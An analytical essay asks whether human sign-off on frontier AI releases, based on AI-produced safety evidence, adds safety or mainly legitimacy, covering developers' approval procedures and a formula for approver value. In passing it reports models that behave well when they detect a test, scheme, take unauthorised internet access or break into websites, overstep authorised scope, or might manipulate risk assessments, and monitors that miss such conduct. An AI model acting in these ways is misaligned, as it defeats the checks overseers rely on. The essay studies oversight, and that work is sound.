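# Human sign-off on decisions backed by AI-produced evidence: does it add safety or mainly legitimacy?

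## What a human sign-off is and what it could be for

A human sign-off is a recorded human decision that is required before a proposed action may go ahead. Hospitals, courts and government departments have long relied on such decisions. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, rely on them too. A named person or a board usually has to approve before one of these companies trains a model further or releases it. AI systems now run many of the tests behind these approvals, analyse the results and write up the conclusions, and some of what they produce may become too long or too strange for any human reader to judge. If that happens, it will be less clear what the approval is for.

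In a hypothetical case, an AI developer's five-member release board receives a 300-page report concluding that the company's next model is safe to release. AI systems designed and ran most of the tests and wrote most of the text, while human researchers chose the questions and read some of the chapters closely. The company will release the model if the board signs and withhold it if the board refuses. Real developers' procedures differ from this one and from each other, but the example includes the details needed for the argument.

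### The parts of a sign-off

The board's sign-off has four parts: a proposal (release this model, to these users, with these safeguards), evidence about the proposal, an approver who can refuse, and a record of who decided and why.

A sign-off differs from similar human roles because the person can refuse to approve. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles in AI systems by cause and effect. They call a required approval a gate, because the process produces nothing until the person acts, and a chance to veto a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can only interrupt it. A sign-off is a gate. If the release went ahead unless the board objected within 72 hours, the board's role would be a switch, even if all five members read every page. Live monitoring is also a switch, because a released model answers its users whether or not an engineer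 is watching, and she can only cut it off. A weekly audit of the logs can only change outputs sent after the audit. A board that gets a copy of the report "for information" can neither block the release nor interrupt it.

Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" without judgement is a necessary step in the process but oversees nothing. They think a well-prepared person at a switch may protect better than a careless one at a gate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists ways a person in a workflow can fail to count: she sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work, or has no authority to stop it. If she arrives too late or lacks authority, there was no sign-off. The other two failures describe a weak sign-off, which the definition has to include because the dispute is over whether weak sign-offs are worth anything.

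A power to refuse can also exist only on paper. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) use a rocket launch as their model, in which controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the launch. They regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as a claim rather than a fact. They also want a record, made before the action, of who decided, who supplied the evidence, who objected, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) applies a similar test, grading human authority over AI-assisted work from 0 to 4. Nominal review against vague criteria scores 1, documented authority to accept, reject or revise scores 3, and a score of 4 requires evidence that includes actual rejections or revisions.

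### What the board is reading

AI-produced evidence means tests, analyses, experiments or written safety arguments that AI systems produce wholly or mostly by themselves. How much of it reaches a board depends on how far automation has gone. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) outline two stages of automation in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Early on, AI agents build test environments, run experiments and monitor a model's outputs, while people set the targets and assemble the final assessment. Later, the agents invent the metrics and increasingly assemble the assessment too, and the human role shrinks to something like a funding body's review of grant results.

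Published work so far is closer to the early stage. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten known faults in model behaviour, with 28 human researchers as the comparison. The paper's claims cover only faults that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and it acknowledges that those measurements are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

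The invented report would most likely be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's illustration, a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing. A developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer examines it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, in this case the board.

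*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In that tradition, engineers maintain a safety case from the first design to decommissioning. The paper objects that safety cases for frontier AI mostly appear at the end, to justify a deployment. It argues that a plane is safe because of the engineering choices behind it, and that not crashing in testing is only part of the argument for its safety. A board that first sees the evidence at release is judging a model after its developers have made most of the choices that affect its safety.

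Bowkis and colleagues define an overall safety assessment as an estimate, given all the evidence, of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming. They use "scheming" to mean covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The definition can be extended to other dangers by estimating, from all the evidence, how likely a model is to be dangerous. Such an estimate can take the form of a safety case, a risk report or one person's considered judgement.

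Combining the evidence is a separate job from producing it. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they fail for a shared reason, say because the model behaves well whenever it detects a test, all three miss it one time in ten, so three tests are no better than one. Even if every chapter of the 300 pages is correct, a conclusion on page one that wrongly assumes independence could understate the chance of a miss by a factor of a hundred.

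Caveats also get lost as evidence passes up to the person who signs off. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how an analyst, an AI summariser and a manager can each do competent work and still lose the assumptions and doubts between them, so that an executive approves something without the grounds that would justify it. Even a long report that keeps nearly all its information can obscure how conditional its main recommendation is. For example, the summary might read "passed" when the result holds only if the model could not tell it was being tested, a condition stated in chapter six. Hill's argument is theoretical, and he does not measure how often this happens.

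### Three grades of approver

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access (understanding what is going on), self-control, and fitting intentions, including the will to do the job attentively. Requiring a signature gives the approver causal power but none of the other three. Approvers fall into three grades according to how much epistemic access they have.

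- **An approver who can judge the content** follows the experiments and can see where one went wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves a test under the file name "scheming_test.py" and so tips off the model under test. A board member of this grade could catch that.
- **An approver who can judge only how the evidence was made** cannot follow the argument itself but can ask who set the pass marks, and when, and whether independent tools agreed. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) builds a checking procedure around such a person. She fixes the claims and the acceptance conditions before the run, and afterwards the records point her to the claims on which tools disagreed or results came out inconclusive.
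- **An approver who can judge neither** sees a favourable conclusion and a line to sign on. She can still refuse. What reason she would have for refusing this report and signing the next one is another matter.

The grade describes a person's relation to a particular piece of evidence, so one board member may be able to judge the content of the chapter on cyberattacks but only how the chapter on the model's internal workings was produced. Her grade can also change as the evidence changes. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written assessments to drift towards concepts and structures that people do not recognise, and they think humans may eventually be unable to evaluate some arguments. This is a forecast, and nobody has yet shown how far or how fast the drift will go.

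People can also misjudge their own grade. The same paper uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding what laboratory tests imply about behaviour in the world is one of them. An approver faced with such a task may feel that she fully understands the content and still be wrong in the same direction every time.

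### Nine roles, four purposes

Rules that call for a human rarely explain what the human is supposed to do. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law already governs such arrangements, lists nine possible roles. It defines a "human in the loop" as anyone involved in a single decision made together with an algorithm, whether or not they are effective, so the list covers much more than sign-offs. The list is illustrative, and one person can fill several roles at once.

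| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | A doctor sets aside a risk score that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness |
| Resilience | Take over, or shut the system down, when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An official explains to a prisoner why he did not get parole |
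| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | A judge, rather than a program, passes sentence |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A physician answers for a treatment chosen with software advice |
| Stand-in | Prove that somebody did something about automation | An agency adds a reviewer so that it can point to one |
| Friction | Slow things down | A trader has to approve each trade that a fast algorithm proposes |
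| Warm body | Keep a human job | A driver stays in the cab of a self-driving truck |
| Interface | Link people to the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details into specialised software and explains the result |

For a release board, these nine reduce to four purposes. Crootof and colleagues do not make this reduction, and it would be different for other decisions. In criminal sentencing, for example, dignity would have to be a separate purpose.

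The corrective role is to catch errors. In one of their cases, Michigan ran an automated system that accused people of unemployment fraud. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human reviewer took part. Reviewers may account for some of that gap, but the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Even so, the audit shows that many errors can remain after human review.

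Making the decision legitimate covers the justificatory role and part of the dignitary role. The dignitary role applies only partly because a release decision judges a model rather than a person. The people who will live with the model can still claim that humans should make such choices, which is a claim about who has the right to decide. Legitimacy also covers the stand-in role, which leads people to believe that somebody has dealt with the problem, whether or not anybody has. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve this role.

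Sign-off can fix accountability for decisions backed by AI-produced evidence just as it does for other decisions. Accountability is an obligation to explain one's conduct to a body that can question and evaluate it. It differs from authority, which Hill defines as permission to commit an organisation, and a person can have one without the other. A "liability sponge", a term that Crootof and colleagues take from M. C. Elish and Tim Hwang, is a person who is blamed for an outcome she had no real power to affect.

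The remaining purpose is to delay while keeping the power to refuse. This combines friction, which provides the delay, with the part of resilience that lets people stop the system. The other part of resilience, taking over by hand, does not apply here because a board can only hold the model back, not do its work.

Two of the roles do not apply to a release board. The warm-body role serves the person in the loop, not the people affected by the decision, and nobody defends a release board as a way to protect its members' jobs. Professionals do often present job protection as error correction, however, so that motive may be present when they argue for keeping their own sign-off. The interface role does not apply because the board does not stand between users and the system.

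What an approver needs depends on the purpose of the sign-off. An approver who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result, as Crootof and colleagues observe. One who is there to give honest reasons needs insight into the machine's decision but no power over it, and a liability sponge needs only to be present. When an approver loses the ability to judge the evidence, the sign-off may therefore fail at one purpose and still serve another about as well as before, so each purpose has to be tested separately.

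### The question stated exactly

A human signature on a decision backed by AI-produced evidence could add safety, or it could mainly add legitimacy. "Safety" here means a lower chance of harm or less severe harm if it occurs. "Legitimacy" means either a right to decide or other people's belief in that right, and one can exist without the other.

A sign-off can add both safety and legitimacy. A board that finds a fatal flaw in the report has made the world safer, and it may also be the proper body to decide. Proof that a signature confers legitimacy is therefore no evidence against its adding safety. The dispute is over what the signature adds to the tests, the safeguards and the report, all of which could exist without it. Its contribution to safety is the difference in harm between two versions of the same company with the same model, one where the board must sign and one where the model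 is released automatically once the report reaches a favourable conclusion. That difference includes indirect effects. For example, researchers who know that five people will read their work may do it more carefully, even if those five have never refused anything.

A sign-off could also reduce safety. *Humanwashing* (2026) challenges the common view that human review protects against system error, and repeats the charge that oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm. Ben Green, in a 2022 article cited by Crootof and colleagues, argues that such requirements often legitimise faulty government tools without fixing them. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar complaint about safety cases, that they give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. In the invented case, the signature would do harm if people dropped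 objections because of it that would otherwise have stopped a dangerous model from being released, or if the company spent less on other safeguards as a result.

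## Who approves frontier models today, and on what evidence

The hypothetical company put its release decision to a board of five. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the decision is made by two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety policy. Claude produces some of the evidence they consider, and in August 2026 Anthropic published a risk assessment that one of its models had reviewed.

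### Anthropic's two approvers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8, 2026. Under this policy, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on what its models can do, how they behave, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. In-house specialists write the draft, and colleagues and usually trusted outside experts comment on weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then use the draft and comments to decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. They send their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have made it. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors.

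The board and the Trust must approve the report themselves only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other AI systems pose anyway. For example, the two executives could not alone approve a report concluding that the industry is running a high risk of catastrophe but that Anthropic's withdrawal would hardly lower it. What counts as a major role is a judgement call, and the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is one of the two executives.

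Risk Reports do not accompany each new model, so approving a report is different from approving a release. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, and that approval is the sign-off in the strict sense. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model. For a model that only its staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after it determines that the risks are significantly greater. The public may therefore first read about such a model weeks after staff start using it.

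The same two people decided under earlier versions of the policy, but they had a stricter rule to apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), reasoning that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The two executives now approve a report that must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it may also pause in other circumstances but is not obliged to.

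| Version | In force from | Change to the approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Staff argue that each model is far enough from a danger threshold; the board no longer approves the tests in advance |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Risk Reports begin; the board and the Trust must approve one if marginal risk analysis plays a major role |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | The Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings |
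| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The requirement for internal review also changed, from comments by "separate internal reviewers" in version 3.0 to "comprehensive internal feedback" in version 3.4, which could also come from people close to the drafting.

Outside review is compulsory if the Trust asks for it. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange one only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is redacted so heavily that a reader of the public version could not tell whether to agree with it. A model is highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research, which version 3.0 set at fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic narrowed the threshold in July, so that it is not crossed if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow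 it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic may have reached the threshold since. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. If that part is the research threshold, any heavily redacted report now needs an outside reviewer.

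Outside reviewers also ordinarily comment after the two executives have made their decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It intends to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may later require this. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed part of the February Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Such a finding can embarrass the company and improve the next report, but under the policy it does not suspend an approval. METR seems to dispute the reasoning more than the result. In October the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*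 that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says the Trust had not used its new power to call for a review when the August report came out, and thinks it should next time.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic says its first policy, from 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. OpenAI now has two: the Preparedness Framework, which covers its own approach to the most serious risks, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union.

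Under the governance framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests that serve as proxies for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A score above the danger threshold does not prove that the model has the ability, so staff also look at evidence such as human experts' attacks on the model and slower outside evaluations. They then make what OpenAI calls a holistic judgement about whether the model has reached a new tier of risk. When they could not rule a tier out, OpenAI has sometimes treated the model as having reached it. OpenAI does not deploy a model until safeguards bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, makes recommendations, and OpenAI may also ask outside experts for theirs.

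The governance framework does not name the person who accepts the risk, but refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee these risks for EU purposes, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees material changes to the governance framework. OpenAI records its assessment in a model report and publishes details in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release.

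Google DeepMind's approval process comes closest to the hypothetical board. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level may go on general release only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. However, the members of that body work for the company whose model they are judging.

### How much of the evidence AI produces

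AI now helps with monitoring, auditing, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and reviewing the final report. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic's own measurements.

The clearest case is a failure Anthropic disclosed in its August report. For eleven months, filters meant to block conversations about biological weapons were off on platforms where outside contractors rated Claude's answers. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, about 50,000 contractors had exchanged nearly 133 million messages with the models. Anthropic screened all of them with another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197, or about one in 111,000. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. People read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse,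 apart from a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

People read 92 of 133 million conversations, or roughly one in 1.4 million. This is good evidence that the flagged conversations were mostly harmless. But reading them cannot show how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, so it cannot establish that nobody used the gap to work on a weapon. Anthropic still raised its estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to low but not negligible, and concluded that other problems of this kind, still unknown to it, had become more likely.

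Anthropic also had an AI model review the report before publication. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or excessively redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the model took 24 minutes and began its review by disclosing a conflict of interest, since the section it was reviewing covered the danger of misaligned models, including Mythos 5. Clubic reports that the model called the section honest and broadly faithful to what Anthropic believed internally, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts allowed. That passage relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, which had repeatedly failed to exclude a body of alignment research. An approver could investigate such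 a specific criticism whoever made it, but the overall verdict is weaker evidence because a model with something to hide might give the same one.

Red-teaming has also become more automated. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding as many ways around its chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system, compared it with the bounties it ran against its biological filters between April 20 and September 11, and reached the goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and judged the comparison, so the result needs outside confirmation.

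AI agents also run alignment experiments, as they did in Anthropic's August 2026 study of known faults in model behaviour. In such work, one AI system can propose a fix and another can help judge whether it worked. An approver who reads the result then relies on AI for both the experiment and its evaluation.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The figure covers all AI research, so the share for safety evidence could be higher or lower. A separate test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers gave 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5 and 62.8 per cent for an unreleased system called Model 2, as thezvi reports. These scores do not measure the share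 of researchers' work that the models have taken over.

Automated monitoring has missed problems that people would have wanted to know about. thezvi points out that in Anthropic's own evaluations, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. He therefore doubts Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would detect a seriously misaligned model. The doubt is fair, though the incidents happened in test environments, and monitoring of everyday internal use may work better.

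### Where people still judge

As models have improved, tests have become less decisive and more depends on human opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". One input, described in the Opus 4.6 system card, was a survey of Anthropic staff. People who work with a model every day know things about it that a benchmark cannot measure, but these people also work for the company that wants to release it and may be poor judges of how much it helps them.

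Anthropic responded by committing to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not rely on those subjective assessments alone. The reports give approvers a longer argument to read, but approvers still have to decide how much to trust it.

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (Axios, 2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the estimate to reflect its uncertainty. Here people chose a more cautious rating than the written argument seemed to support because they did not fully trust the argument. Anthropic's staff use Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but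 the company has no plan to release it. Anthropic has not said that the model is too dangerous to release, and thezvi suggests that it may be specialised for internal work.

### What outside rules ask of the approval

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI, but it does not apply to a developer's decision to release a general-purpose model. It covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), disregard an output and stop the system. Most of these requirements enable people to intervene but don't make their approval a condition of using an output. The article does require approval for remote biometric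 identification, where, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026).

Frontier developers have other duties under the same act if their general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and the EU's code of practice spells these out. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it complies by assessing the risks, determining whether they are acceptable, writing a model report and giving its Irish directors oversight. Because the determination comes before deployment, the code bears on the release decision, but OpenAI makes the determination itself.

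California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. The law does not specify who must approve a release. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026). Companies can meet such laws with a document weaker than their voluntary policy. Policy advocate Nathan Calvin, as relayed by thezvi, objects that Anthropic's separate compliance framework places no binding limits on internal deployment.

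Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026 that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). An auditor or committee approves a model only if the company cannot release it without that body's consent.

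Also in September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could see evidence while staff are still producing it, which would partly fix the problem of outside review coming too late, but this access does not give them the power to refuse approval. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November 30 essay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he called for laws that would require companies to assess risks before training or internal deployment, have government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and let regulators block training as well as release. Such laws, which are only a proposal for now, would create an approver who does not work for the developer.

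### Present approvers on the three grades

Someone approving Anthropic's August report could judge parts of it on their content, for example by reading all 62 of the outside conversations that Sonnet 5 flagged. METR's review of the February report also shows that qualified outsiders, given private material, could follow the argument about automated research well enough to say it fell short.

For other parts, the approver could judge only how the evidence was produced. She could not read 133 million messages, but she could ask how often Sonnet 5 misses dangerous ones that testers have planted. She would also have to rely on testing for Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as doing complex reasoning that leaves no trace in their written thoughts. The company's evidence is that the models do badly on tests of these abilities, and it accepts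 that several of its other claims would fail if this one did. She could ask how hard testers tried to elicit the abilities, but she could not directly confirm that the models lack them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both planned for evidence that people may be unable to judge reliably, though neither describes its current evidence as beyond human judgement. OpenAI's highest tier for loss of control, which it calls exploratory, describes a model so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion. Anthropic expects that once AI automates research, AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate it. It recommends treating key evidence as possibly suspect from then on.

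It is harder to tell where the actual approvers fall on this scale. Anthropic requires its outside reviewers to know how dangerous-capability tests can mislead, and bars them from having a financial interest in the company. It sets no such conditions for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision.

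## Sign-off as a check that catches errors

Anthropic's two executives may know less about dangerous-capability tests than the specialists who draft their Risk Reports, but their approval could still catch errors. A second reviewer can stop an error the first missed if she knows something the first didn't, even if she knows less overall. Suppose AI agents test a model for signs of scheming and find none. A board member who remembers that last year's model learned to recognise the company's test environment has good reason to doubt the result, even if she doesn't know how to run the tests.

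Software companies already rely on this reasoning. Amazon has reportedly told its junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column republished in The Straits Times. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, a maintainer, who decides which changes go into a software project, rejected malicious code from an AI agent.

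A second reviewer helps only if she makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the tests stop 90 of 100 dangerous models, and the other ten reach the board with favourable reports. Working alone, the board would have spotted 80 of the 100. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the tests, it will stop about eight of the ten. But if the 80 it would have spotted are all among the 90 that the tests stopped, it will stop none. The board's value as a check therefore depends on how well it spots dangerous models that pass the tests, and its skill at spotting dangerous models in general is a poor guide to this. A board that learns about a model mainly from a report on those tests is likely to miss the same dangers.

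### What the check is worth

The detection rate, *d*, is the share of dangerous models that the approver refuses. The false refusal rate, *f*, is the share of safe models that she refuses. Both rates here cover only models that reach her with a favourable report, because without her the company would release exactly those models. Let *p* be the chance that a model presented as safe is in fact dangerous, *L* the loss if the company releases a dangerous model, and *C* the benefit lost if it withholds a safe one. On average, her sign-off then gains, per model:

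*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

The part before the minus sign is the harm she prevents, and the part after it is the benefit she gives up by refusing safe models. The total is above zero only if

*d* / *f* > (1 − *p*) × *C* / (*p* × *L*)

For example, let *p* be 2 per cent, *L* 100 and *C* 10, in any unit that measures both harm and benefit. A dangerous model then does ten times as much harm as a safe one does good, but safe models are 49 times as common. For sign-off to produce a net gain, the approver has to be more than 4.9 times as likely to refuse a dangerous model as a safe one. If she refuses 50 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones, she prevents 1.00 of harm and gives up 0.49 of benefit, a net gain of 0.51 per model. If she refuses 5 per cent of each, she gives up the same benefit but prevents only 0.10 of harm, a net loss of 0.39 per model.

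An approver who refuses 5 per cent of each does no better than one who refuses every twentieth report unread. When *d* equals *f*, the formula reduces to *d* × [*p* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *C*], where the bracketed part is what the company would gain by refusing every model. In the example that is 2 − 9.8, or −7.8, and an approver who refuses a twentieth of all models causes a twentieth of that loss. She can help only if refusing every model would be better than approving every model, and in that case the company shouldn't be releasing models on the strength of these reports at all.

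The required ratio changes a great deal with the inputs:

| Chance that a model presented as safe is dangerous | Loss from releasing a dangerous model | Benefit lost by withholding a safe one | Ratio of *d* to *f* that sign-off must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 10 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.49 |

The better the tests are, the more accurate an approver must be to improve on releasing everything. If better tests cut the chance of a dangerous model getting through from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, an approver who was good enough before may now do more harm than good. She can be less accurate when the stakes are higher, and with a loss of 1,000, even random refusals improve on releasing everything. But the risk that a frontier model could cause a catastrophe is a stronger argument for releasing nothing until the evidence improves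 than for sign-off. An approver's ability to tell good reports from bad ones matters most when neither releasing everything nor releasing nothing is clearly right.

The formula assumes that a refusal prevents the whole loss, although staff may go on using a refused model inside the company. It also leaves out her indirect effects on other people's work. For example, testers might be less careful if they expect her to catch their mistakes.

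### Refusing on a bad report and refusing a good one

If a report finds that a model is dangerous and the board refuses to release it, the tests have caught the problem, and a rule blocking every model with an unfavourable report would have had the same result. If the board refuses to release a model despite a favourable report, it adds a check of its own, so only these refusals count towards *d* and *f*.

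"OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (Reuters, September 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, which it had planned for October 2026. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what it was authorised to do. The decision suggests that OpenAI acts on at least some bad results, even when that means giving up a planned release. But because the tests found the problem, the case is not evidence that the people in charge would have noticed it if the tests had missed it.

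The two kinds of refusal can be hard to tell apart when a report contains both good and bad news. The hypothetical report, for instance, might give the result as "passed" on page one and qualify it in chapter six. A board that refuses because of chapter six has added a check, even though the testers wrote the caveat themselves, because a company that automatically released models whenever page one was favourable would have released this one.

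METR criticised Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic's staff chose a higher risk rating in August. Both cases come close to refusing a favourable report, because people questioned a reassuring text, but neither led to a refusal. Frontier developers do not appear to publish how often their approvers refuse a model with a favourable report, so outsiders cannot work out either rate for them. The available evidence comes from people in other settings who were checking other kinds of machines.

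### What oversight rules ask of people

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) is the broadest review of that evidence. It covers 41 documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-scoring tools used in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions made solely by machine, a requirement that an agency can meet by adding a reviewer who does almost nothing. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. The other seven ask for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that the reviewer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information.

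Green compared these demands with research on how people work with automated systems and concluded that people cannot reliably meet any of them. Much of the problem is automation bias. It can lead people to overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning, as a release board would if it never asked about a risk that the report didn't mention. It can also lead them to follow the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it, as the board would if it accepted the advice on page one after reading the contradictory evidence in chapter six.

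People also reject good advice. American judges often override risk-scoring tools, frequently to detain defendants whom the tools recommended releasing, so their false refusal rate is probably high. Police in London had a low detection rate instead. Green reports that they judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Telling the police to be more sceptical might only have led them to reject more correct matches.

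Green's conclusion rests on his reading of many studies rather than a pooled estimate. He mentions at least one exception, in which staff who screened child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Most of his examples involve officials who make many similar decisions about individuals. A release board makes a few big decisions and can take weeks over each. The extra time should help, but the board also gets far less practice.

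A high rate of agreement with a machine can limit how many of its errors people catch. In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and the person using it confirms or changes its assessment. Users agree with it 96.8 per cent of the time, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, although only 18 per cent of its positive predictions prove right. Most of its assessments may still be correct, and agreeing with those is no mistake. But if, say, a fifth of all assessments were wrong, users could catch at most 16 per cent of the errors, because they change only 3.2 per cent of assessments.

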